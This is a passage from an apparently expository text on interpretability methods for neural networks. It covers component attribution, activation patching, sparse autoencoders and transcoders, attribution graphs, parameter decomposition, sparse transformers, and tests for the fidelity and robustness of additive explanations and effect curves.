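Shah and colleagues therefore ablate many components at once. Their method, component attribution, works on one input at a time:

1. Choose a random subset of the components, switch them off, and record the network's output for the input.
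2. Repeat this many thousands of times with new subsets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were on.

The result is a formula with one weight per component:

output ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the components left on

This is an additive model whose features are the on/off states of the components. One tests it by drawing new random subsets of components and comparing its predictions with the network's outputs.

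One of their experiments used ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters. The researchers ran 100,000 trials, each with 5% of the filters (1,136) switched off. They measured the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. On new subsets of the same size, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true margins, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of switching off each filter alone. A filter's effect in the intact network can evidently differ a lot from its effect when more than a thousand others are off.

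A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. Some of that must be estimation error, since the regression has 22,720 weights to fit, and some is probably interaction, which a sum cannot represent. The 5% rate also makes the method nearly unable to detect redundant pairs, as the last row of the table shows. A higher rate would switch off more pairs together but move the network further from its normal state.

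The weights describe one image, so Shah and colleagues compare them across groups of images to learn what each filter does more generally. For each filter, they take its average weight on the images whose predictions they want to change, subtract its average weight on other images, and divide by the standard error of the difference. They then ablate the filters with the most extreme scores. Ablating eight filters lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact.

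In another test, they trained a smaller network on images in which a blue square often marked airplanes. Adding the square to test images then cut accuracy to 37%. Ablating 25 of the 2,306 filters raised that accuracy to 84% and changed accuracy on images without the square by no more than one percentage point. Because these edits changed the network's behaviour in the intended way on new images, they give stronger evidence than the correlations do that researchers can locate a behaviour from the weights, though they do not show what each filter computes.

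### Patching in a value from another input

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it produces for a different input. The two inputs usually differ only in the detail of interest. For example, a language model should continue "Mary and Amy met, and Amy handed a pen to" with "Mary". The analyst runs the model on this clean sentence and on a corrupted one with other names, then reruns the clean sentence with one component's output replaced by its output from the corrupted run. If the score for "Mary" falls, the component carries information about the names.

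He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the effect of a component v as

effect(v) = average over pairs of |output(clean input, v set to its corrupted value) − output(clean input)|

Patching avoids giving a component values it would never produce, but the rest of the network still receives a mixture of activations from two sentences. Patching can also miss redundancy, because a second component may still supply the name. Patching in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, is like the second row of the table and would show an effect for both components.

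Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. A faster approximation multiplies the output's gradient with respect to the component (how steeply the output changes with it) by the change from the component's original value to its patched value. This covers all components with two runs and one backward pass, but it fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose a component has value v, and the output equals v up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger v. Patching v from 3 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. He et al. instead average the gradient over evenly spaced points between the original and patched values. In this example, the gradient is 1 over a third of the range and 0 over the rest, so the estimate is −3 × ⅓ = −1, which is correct.

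### Learning a dictionary of features

Patching an attention head or a neuron tells us little if it serves many purposes. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts from the mixed activations. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

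ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, a is the list of feature activations, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Each column of W_dec is one feature's pattern across the neurons. In its basic form, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N)

with every pattern held to length 1. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises activity. In the two-neuron example, we can write concept A as one unit of A alone. We can also write it as 1.5 units of A plus half a unit each of B and C, because the three patterns cancel when added in equal amounts. Both rebuild x perfectly, but the activity is 1 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so training prefers the first.

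The penalty also makes the activations too small. For a concept present at strength 1, with λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at an activation of 0.9.

A transcoder has a similar design but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP's computation. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder's activity penalty is λ × tanh(c × length of the feature's output pattern × activation), summed over features. Because tanh levels off at 1, increasing the activation of an already strongly active feature adds little to the penalty.

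Describing a behaviour takes far fewer features from such dictionaries than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Marks and colleagues on how a small language model, Pythia-70M, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 dictionary features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. But researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and a larger dictionary may split one concept into several narrower ones, a problem called feature splitting.

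### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues connect features into an attribution graph, which traces how a model produces one token for one prompt. They first build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's features for all the MLPs. For an 18-layer language model, their largest transcoder had 10 million features. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with very high confidence.

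A model that differs half of the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular prompt, so the researchers correct it for each one. They add error terms equal to whatever the transcoder gets wrong at each position and layer, and they freeze the attention patterns, which determine where each head looks. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of source feature s to target feature t is

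edge(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

where the weight adds up all the direct routes between the two features. Multiplying activations by weights in this way is easy to read, much like the terms of a linear model.

In one example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path ran through features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, then to a feature for saying "DAG". Other features represented being inside an acronym. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method freezes and does not explain.

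A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth, with a 20% reduction in the behaviour explained, but can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The error terms guarantee the exact match on the prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore perturb features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses generally matched the predictions in direction and pattern, with some deviations. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode later replicated and extended the method, and described their work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features.

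### Splitting the weights themselves

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that a graph built from a learned dictionary may partly reflect the dictionary instead of the network. Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into components instead of using a learned dictionary. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach more practical. Both methods look for components that add up to the original weights, are individually simple, and are needed only a few at a time.

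Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each of these subcomponents measures how strongly its input points in one direction (V) and writes a proportional amount in another direction (U). A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a subcomponent's importance is g, its strength can be set anywhere from g to 1 without changing the output much, so a subcomponent with importance 0 can be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between.

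Training penalises high importance, frequent use and changes in the output. It looks for such changes by trying random strengths and strengths chosen by an adversary, a procedure that searches for the combination that changes the output most. This rules out some misleading accounts. In the redundancy example, A and B cannot both have importance 0, because switching both off lowers the output to 1. But marking only A or only B as important would pass the test. The shortest description includes only one of them, and the outputs don't determine which, much as concurvity lets credit move between curves.

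The finished decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Bushnaq and colleagues measured what they preserve by the loss on new text and by the share of the original training compute that would have produced an equally good model:

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
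| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The difference in loss is small, but late in training it takes a lot of compute to lower the loss even slightly. An explanation that covers only the subcomponents marked as important therefore describes a considerably weaker model.

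Single behaviours are easier to test. In the text "< u , v", the network gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Ablating one subcomponent lowers it to 0.158, ablating another lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. The separate drops in probability add up to 0.693, more than the joint drop of 0.501. If the subcomponents were redundant, the joint drop would be larger than the sum of the separate ones. In log-odds, however, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint drop is 3.22, so the effects are almost exactly additive. Whether the subcomponents appear to interact therefore depends on the scale, as it can for input features.

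Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one subcomponent so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method using 947 examples had fewer side effects. They chose this task because the network seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

### How much behaviour the parts recover

Studies of different networks use different measures, so their results do not form a ranking.

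| Network | What researchers replaced or kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer language model (Ameisen and colleagues) | All MLPs replaced by transcoder features | Same next token on 50% of prompts |
| 67-million-parameter language model (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Only the important subcomponents kept | 8–12% of training compute recovered |

*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that they explain 70–80% of the variance of the activations they predict in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. It also gives two scores for the attribution graphs. Completeness, about 0.95, is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms. The replacement score, about 0.8, is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. It is lower because a path with several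 steps can pass through an error term at any of them. Neither score measures whether the features work the way the original network does.

Transcoders also work to some extent on images. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, without error terms. On 512 prompts, the new pictures were qualitatively the same as the originals, though not identical. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing the late layers of a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, kept accuracy close to the original. Replacing all layers at every image position lowered accuracy, which suggests that the early processing of image patches is harder to imitate.

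Bushnaq and colleagues compared their subcomponents with transcoders on the same small language model. With the usual training objectives, the subcomponents preserved more of the model's performance for a given number of active parts. This comparison slightly favored the subcomponents, since only they had been trained to match the final output. When the researchers trained both methods with the same objectives, the subcomponents no longer had a clear advantage, but the transcoders did worse whenever the test differed from what they had been trained for.

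One weakness of parameter decomposition is that the learned components may reflect the training objective rather than the network's computation, a concern Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) raise in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. The adversarial test partly addresses this concern, because arbitrary components should fail it. When the adversary had 20 steps to search for subcomponent strengths that damage the predictions, the decomposition held up moderately well, with a divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 (identical predictions would give zero). The divergence rose to 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents completely change the output.

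Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfect robustness may be the wrong goal. An adversary can add up many tiny, meaningless contributions from unused parts of the network into a large effect that would never arise in practice. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that an analyst is likely to perform. This standard is reasonable for editing one behaviour, but they admit they do not know how much robustness is enough to combine many explanations into one. They think their method should achieve more robustness than it does.

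### From one prompt to all inputs

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt, while a modular global explanation has to hold across the data. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the weights between features without reference to a prompt. Many of these weights connect features that are rarely active together, so they add interference that the graph for a single prompt leaves out. The approach worked for the addition of small numbers.

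Explanations that are accurate for every single input can still fail to combine. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which someone builds a separate component for each training example, designed to give the right output on that example, and marks it as needed only there. This reproduces the network on all the training data, but it is only a lookup table. Their method excludes it by requiring that components marked as unneeded can also stay on without affecting the output. If set S₁ explains input x₁ and set S₂ explains x₂, a network with both sets switched on should still handle both inputs:

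f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂), and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ and S₂)

In principle, one could merge explanations of single inputs into explanations of tasks, and those into an explanation of the whole network. A graph for predicting the closing bracket ">" shows why this is difficult. Its 14 subcomponents were enough to predict ">" when the rest were turned off, but the graph failed completely when an adversary could set the strengths of the rest.

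He and colleagues start from tasks instead of single inputs. They look for modular circuits, small groups of connected components that several tasks share, and give each a short description of its function. The aim is a vocabulary that an analyst can reuse for a new task without interpreting every component again. They set five criteria for a good vocabulary:

- Consistency: a circuit has the same function in different tasks.
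- Locality: its components are close together in the network and do related things.
- Reusability: it appears in many tasks.
- Composability: connected circuits pass on information that the next one uses.
- Globality: the vocabulary is small enough to manage.

Their program first finds the important components for each task by approximate patching and keeps the groups shared across tasks. It then divides these groups into circuits and has a language model describe each circuit from the text that activates it. The researchers applied it to an 8-billion-parameter medical language model, using four tasks to find the circuits and four others to test them. The circuits were more reusable than those from simpler methods, appearing in 32–37% of the test tasks compared with at most 21%. However, their functions were hardly more consistent than those of randomly chosen groups. Consistency, the largest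 share of tasks in which a circuit kept the same function, was only 0.26–0.40 for the circuits and 0.26–0.37 for the random groups.

He and his colleagues then tested the program on GPT-2 Small, using two tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. It recovered 23 of the 25 known components for completing sentences like the one about Mary and Amy, and 7 of the 8 for forming acronyms. But these counts don't penalise extra components, so a program that selected every attention head would recover all 25.

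Some of the descriptions are also too broad to test. One of them, "extracting and assessing contextual relevance", could fit most of a language model. In the sentence task, it describes both heads that copy names and a head that suppresses repeated names. In the acronym task, nearly the same phrase describes heads that copy letters.

### Training a network with few connections

A network can be easier to separate into parts if its training limits the connections, just as an additive model is easier to separate than a black box. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few inputs and outputs, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

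They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other node at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

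The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP computes two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of them are outside the circuit.

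Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and lead the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did similarly capable dense models. This is unusually strong evidence for the explanation, which correctly predicted a failure that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

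Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim went down to individual weights and asked whether a short description could say when each one matters over all kinds of text. They switched a weight off and gave a language model the passages where the predictions changed most. The language model then wrote rules that said where the weight should matter, such as inside quotation marks. A good rule has to account for the damage:

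recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off everywhere − normal loss)

If switching off a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and restoring it only where its rule applies brings the loss back to 2.02, the rule recovers 80% of the damage. A weight passed if its rule recovered at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high.

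| Network | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The drop from 12.0% to 0.4% for the last model suggests that a description may fail on new text if researchers have checked it only on the text they used to write it. Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable short description, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does in those cases.

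The main objection to sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable systems. Gao and colleagues reply that sparse and dense networks may share many of the same circuits, and the bracket mistake is some evidence that they do. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using learned maps called bridges to translate each model's activations into the other's.

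In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to translate the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results come from two hand-picked signals in a four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary.

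## Checking that the parts describe the model

Researchers test a proposed circuit in a neural network by switching off components and measuring how the output changes. Effect curves and additive explanations need testing too, because a plot can look clear and still describe the model badly. A reviewer can start with simple arithmetic on existing predictions before moving on to tests that require retraining.

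### Adding up the parts

For each row, the reviewer adds the constant to the height of every curve at that row's feature values, then compares the sum with what f returns. How closely the two agree is the explanation's fidelity. The uninterpreted variation ratio that Asashiba and colleagues use expresses the disagreement as a share of variance:

U = sum over rows of [f(row) − sum of the parts]² / sum over rows of [f(row) − average prediction]²

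If U is 0, the parts reproduce every prediction. If U is 1, they do no better than giving every row the average prediction.

The group of patients in which smoking and high blood pressure are correlated can serve as a test case. Their average prediction is 33. Marginal averaging gives effects of ±10 for smoking and ±15 for blood pressure, while conditional averaging gives ±19 and ±21.

| Patients | Share | Prediction | Sum of marginal curves | Sum of conditional curves |
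|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 40% | 10 | 8 | −7 |
| Only smoke | 10% | 20 | 28 | 31 |
| Only high blood pressure | 10% | 30 | 38 | 35 |
| Both | 40% | 60 | 58 | 73 |

The squared errors average 16 for the marginal curves and 198 for the conditional ones. The predictions have a variance of 521, so U is 3% for the marginal curves and 38% for the conditional ones. The conditional curves fail because of the double counting described earlier, and they give patients with neither condition a risk of −7%.

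Forgetting to centre the curves causes a similar failure. The partial dependence is 40% for smokers and 45% for patients with high blood pressure, so adding the uncentred values gives a smoker with high blood pressure a risk of 85%.

U can also be high when every curve is correct. In the earlier model 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄, the curves for X₁ and X₂ are rightly flat, so no curve shows their interaction. The interaction has a variance of 9. The other two terms are correlated, because X₃ is +1 or −1 and X₄ varies around it with a variance of 1. Together they have a variance of 13, so U is 9/22, or 41%. Adding a surface for X₁ and X₂ would reduce U to zero. If U stays high with all the pairs included, the model may depend on combinations of three or more features.

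No agreed threshold separates a good U from a bad one. In Ko's tests on ten data sets, the parts left 0.1% of the variance unexplained for data on heart disease and breast cancer, but 19% for a data set with 90 features. The model's own error is a useful yardstick. An explanation describes the model poorly if it differs from the model's predictions by more than those predictions differ from the real outcomes.

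### Learning the parts from the model's outputs

An analyst can also choose the curves so that they add up as well as possible. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, do this by distillation, which means training a simple model, the student, to imitate a complex one, the teacher:

1. Run the black box on the rows of a data set and record its outputs. The real outcomes play no part.
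2. Fit an additive model to these outputs, using either splines or small trees as in the Explainable Boosting Machine.
3. Plot the student's shape functions as the explanation.

The student minimises the average over rows of

[f(row) − constant − h₁(x₁) − h₂(x₂) − … − h_p(x_p)]²

where each h is a shape function. Maximum Interpretation Decomposition also looks for the closest sum, but adds rules for dividing the effects between single features and pairs. Distillation needs only one prediction per row, far fewer than partial dependence.

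In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues compared distilled curves with other ways of explaining a neural network. They measured the root mean squared difference between the network's outputs and the sum of the curves. Lower values are better, and the units differ between columns.

| Curves | Bike rentals | Loan scores | Pneumonia deaths (log-odds) |
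|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, small trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 0.35 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 0.47 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 0.46 |

The distilled curves were bound to do well because they are trained to minimise this error. On the loan data, partial dependence had more than twice their error, which Tan and colleagues attribute to its curves being much too smooth.

On the bike data, all three kinds of curve fail by the standard above. The network's error against the actual rentals is 0.38, but the best curves' error against the network is 0.92. The likely reason is the interaction between the hour and the working day, which no sum of single-feature curves can represent. When Tan and colleagues let the student include pairs of features, its error against the actual rentals fell from 0.98 to 0.60.

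Shapley values add up to the prediction for each row of data by construction, so an analyst could report a perfect match even though averaging the values into one curve per feature breaks it. On the bike data, the values for individual rows predicted actual rentals with an error of 0.37, about as well as the network itself, while the averaged curves had an error of 1.02. The reviewer therefore has to test the sum of the averaged curves, because those are what readers will see.

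Curves can also predict the real outcomes well without matching the model closely. On the pneumonia data, the averaged Shapley curves had an AUC of 0.823, slightly above the 0.822 of both the distilled curves and the network, but they were further from the network's outputs than the distilled curves were. Even the distilled curves had a typical error of 0.35, enough to turn a predicted risk of 10% into about 14% or 7%.

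### Data with known effects

When U is low, the curves add up to the right total, but that total may still be divided wrongly among them, especially with concurvity. The reviewer can look for such mistakes by running the method on cases where the correct division is known.

Asashiba and colleagues use a standard test formula with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

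The curves for x₄ and x₅ should be straight lines that rise by 10 and 5, respectively. The curve for x₃ should be a parabola whose ends are 5 higher than its middle. The remaining five features do not appear in the formula, so their curves should be flat. A clear slope for x₆ would mean an error in either the method or the trained model. To find out which, the reviewer can first apply the method to the formula itself, without training anything, so that any error must come from the method.

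An explanation of a model should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as what it got right. Tan and colleagues simulated 50,000 rows in which the target was the sum of eight curves, one per feature, and two more features had no effect. They trained a large neural network, which had an error of 0.14, and a small one, whose error was more than three times as large. An additive model trained directly on the data had an error of only 0.02, so additive curves could represent the truth almost perfectly. But the curves distilled from the large network missed some of the sharp turns, and those distilled from the small network differed much more from the truth. Partial dependence showed similar differences. The distilled curves thus reproduced what each network had learned, including its mistakes.

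In the earlier paper, Tan and colleagues also used the curves to predict where the networks would make errors. The large network's error rose from 0.14 to 0.17 on inputs where its curves differed from the true ones, and the small network's error fell from 0.48 to 0.42 on inputs where its curves were right. Both changes are small but in the predicted direction.

Interactions make it harder to say what the right curve is. Tan and colleagues added three of them to the formula, including x₁x₂ and |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|, with every feature between −1 and 1. The product x₁x₂ averages to zero over either feature, so it left the curves for x₁ and x₂ unchanged. The second interaction averages 1/(2|x₄| + 1) over x₃, which is 1 when x₄ is 0 and ⅓ when x₄ is −1 or 1, so it added a peak to the curve for x₄. The correct reference for a curve is the main effect from functional ANOVA, which includes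 such averages. A reviewer who compared the x₄ curve only with the formula's separate x₄ term would wrongly report a failure.

The features in these tests are independent, so the tests cannot reveal double counting between correlated features. A better test keeps the real feature columns and changes only the outcomes. Tan and colleagues did this with the bike data by adding 1.0 to the outcome wherever humidity was between 55 and 65. After they retrained the network, the humidity curve had a bump in that range, as it should.

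They then doubled the rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18. This time a bump appeared in two curves, one for temperature and one for "feeling" temperature, although they had chosen the rows by temperature alone. The two features have a correlation of 0.988. The network may have spread the effect over both, or the student may have done so while imitating the network, and it is hard to tell which from the network's outputs on real rows. Readers should interpret the curves of such highly correlated features together.

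In another test, Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia data in which experts had replaced exact measurements with a few broad ranges. They trained the student model on the exact measurements and the network's outputs. The student's curves for respiration rate and blood oxygen had steps at the boundaries of the experts' ranges, although it was never given those boundaries.

### New rows and a retrained model

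An effect curve depends on the data used to compute it as well as on the model. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For any positive x₁, the partial dependence is the share of rows with a positive x₂. If that share is 50%, the curve is flat at 0.5, but if it is 80%, the curve jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as x₁ goes from negative to positive.

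A reviewer can measure how much a feature's curve depends on the choice of rows by drawing random samples of the rows, with replacement, and recomputing the curve for each sample. If the curve slopes upwards in some samples and downwards in others, there are too few rows to determine the feature's effect.

Baniecki and colleagues also derive a limit on how far partial dependence can move at any point:

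change in the curve ≤ 2 × B × d

B is the largest absolute prediction, and d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features, meaning the largest change in the probability of any event. Suppose the share of patients with high blood pressure rises from 50% to 60%, so that d is 0.1. The partial dependence for smokers rises from 40 to 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44. The limit on this change is 2 × 60 × 0.1 = 12. The limit is loose, but B is the only information about the model needed to calculate it.

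The corresponding limit for accumulated local effects (ALE) depends on the model's steepest slope and the distance from the left end of the curve. It weakens towards the right because ALE adds up steps, and errors in the steps can add up too. It does not cover tree ensembles, whose predictions jump and so have no steepest slope.

In experiments with neural networks, Baniecki and colleagues changed the data used to compute the curves, either at random or in ways chosen to move the curves as far as possible. The chosen changes could usually move the curves drastically on diabetes data from 768 patients, but the curves were often hard to move far on simulated data with 5,000 rows. Partial dependence was on average more robust than the conditional mean, plausibly because a conditional mean uses only the rows near one value. Baniecki and colleagues caution that their estimates of distances and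 conditional means contain errors, and their networks all come from one benchmark collection.

Next, the reviewer retrains the model several times, each time on resampled data with a new random starting point, and plots the curves together. If equally accurate models give curves that slope in different directions, the explanation describes only one training run, and the reviewer should not base a general claim on it.

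However, agreement between the curves is weaker evidence than disagreement, because retraining reveals variance but not bias. Heiß and colleagues computed partial dependence curves for boosted trees trained on strongly correlated features. Nearly all of the error in those curves was bias, so retraining would have made them look reliable.

Baniecki and colleagues prove that the curves of two models never differ by more than the largest difference between the models' predictions. Only realistic rows count towards that difference for the conditional mean, but impossible rows also count for partial dependence, so two models that agree on every realistic row can still have different partial dependence curves.

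A good explanation should change when the model changes completely. Baniecki and colleagues tested this on six data sets by adding random noise to the weights of trained networks, one layer after another. Partial dependence and the conditional mean changed considerably, but ALE changed much less in many cases, so they conclude that it fails the test. This result qualifies the usual advice to prefer ALE when features are correlated, because a curve that stays the same after the model has lost what it learned is poor evidence of what the model does. However, the test used small neural networks, so it is little evidence about tree ensembles. An analyst who relies on ALE can scramble a copy of the model and check that the curve changes when the predictions do.

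### Removing one part

An explanation may claim that the model relies on a certain interaction. Ko tests such claims with a procedure called component surgery:

1. Split the prediction function into main effects and interactions.
2. Select one term, such as the strongest interaction between two features.
3. Subtract that term from every prediction.
4. Measure the model's performance on test data before and after.

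This procedure produced the 0.023 drop in R² for Californian house prices mentioned earlier. The drop's standard deviation over ten repetitions was about 0.004, so it is not a chance result. Removing almost any sizeable term from a well-fitted model would reduce its accuracy, so Ko goes too far in considering the drop proof that the interaction is essential to the model. Comparing the interaction with other terms of similar size would show whether it is unusually important.

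If performance does not change, the model's accuracy does not depend on the part, even if its plot is striking. If performance improves, the model has probably overfitted in that part. In both cases the plot may still describe the model correctly, because a model can respond to a feature even when doing so does not improve its accuracy.

The result also depends on how the analyst split the function. For the patients above, suppose that the predictions equal the true risks, so R² starts at 1. Removing the interaction and keeping the sum of the main effects lowers R² to 0.97 with the marginal main effects and to 0.62 with the conditional ones. The drop is larger with the conditional split because its "interaction" also corrects the double counting. This makes the interaction look twelve times as important, for the same model and pair of features. Ko's method assumes independent features, but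 the latitude and longitude of Californian homes are clearly related, so part of the 0.023 may come from the split.

Component surgery does not retrain the model, so the drop measures only how much this trained model relies on the term. A model trained without the term might do nearly as well, as with "working day" in the bike data.

### Where a good average hides a bad fit

U is an average over all rows, so it can be low even when the curves fit a small group poorly. For the marginal curves in the first table, U is only 3%. But for the fifth of patients with exactly one of the two conditions, the model predicts 20 and 30, while the curves add up to 28 and 38, respectively. The squared error for these patients is 64 and the variance of their predictions is 25, so U is 256%. The curves approximate their predictions less accurately than the group's average of 25 would. For the remaining patients,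 U is 0.6%.

The reviewer should therefore calculate U separately for groups that matter to the decision, such as age groups or people with rare combinations of conditions. To find badly described groups that are hard to guess in advance, the reviewer can train a small decision tree to predict the size of the explanation's error in each row, or use the regional methods described earlier.

The direction of a curve needs the same check. Tan and colleagues examined a neural network trained on data from FICO, a credit-scoring company. FICO had encouraged participants in a competition to make the predictions move in a prescribed direction for 16 features. The curves had the right direction for 15 of them. The exception was the curve for the number of months since an applicant last opened an account, which rose when it should have fallen. The curves from partial dependence and averaged Shapley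 values also rose. When the researchers varied this feature in the network itself, predictions rose for 70% of the applicants. All three kinds of curve showed this average direction, but not that the other 30% of applicants didn't follow it.

### What a report should disclose

Someone can also deliberately build a model whose effect curves look harmless even though its predictions are harmful. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a model therefore needs to look beyond the curves, by running the model on cases they choose and comparing its predictions and errors between groups.

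A report that relies on effect curves or an additive explanation should state:

- which trained model the curves describe, and whether the reviewer could run it
- which rows produced the curves, how many there were, and whether the model had trained on them
- the scale of the output, such as probabilities or log-odds
- the averaging rule, the way the analyst centred the curves, and the number of grid points or intervals
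- where the data are sparse, and which features are so strongly correlated that readers should interpret their curves together
- the share of variance left unexplained on new rows, with single features only and with pairs
- the same share for the worst-described group, and the size of that group
- the results on data with known effects, and whether those data had realistic correlations
- how far the curves moved with resampled rows and with retrained models, and the number of repetitions
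- which parts the analyst removed, how they split the function, and how much performance changed
- which of these tests the analyst did not run.

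## Explaining the whole model at once

Someone who reads effect curves has to combine them to predict what the model will do with a new row, and any errors in the curves carry over into that prediction. A whole-model explanation removes that step. An analyst can train a model small enough to read in full, or train a small model to imitate a large one. Two narrower approaches are to find the few features that nearly determine a model's answers and to work out the complete algorithm inside a small neural network.

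### Models small enough to read

A scoring system is a model that a person can apply by adding a few whole numbers. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey that shares its title with Molnar's book, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) reproduce one that screens patients for sleep apnea. A patient screens positive if these points add up to more than 1:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
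| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A slim woman of 65 with high blood pressure scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and screens positive. Without high blood pressure, she would score −2 and screen negative.

The points distinguish only 24 kinds of patient, so a reader can work through them all. A man screens positive if he is at least 60, has high blood pressure, or has a body mass index of at least 30. A woman screens positive if at least two of these hold: she is at least 60, she has high blood pressure, her body mass index is at least 40. These two rules describe the model exactly for every possible patient, so the model is simulatable in Lipton's sense.

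Rule lists and sparse trees can be as short as scoring systems. A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user tries in order until one applies, and a sparse tree is a decision tree with few leaves. Both suit data with complicated interactions, which a scoring system cannot represent because it only adds points.

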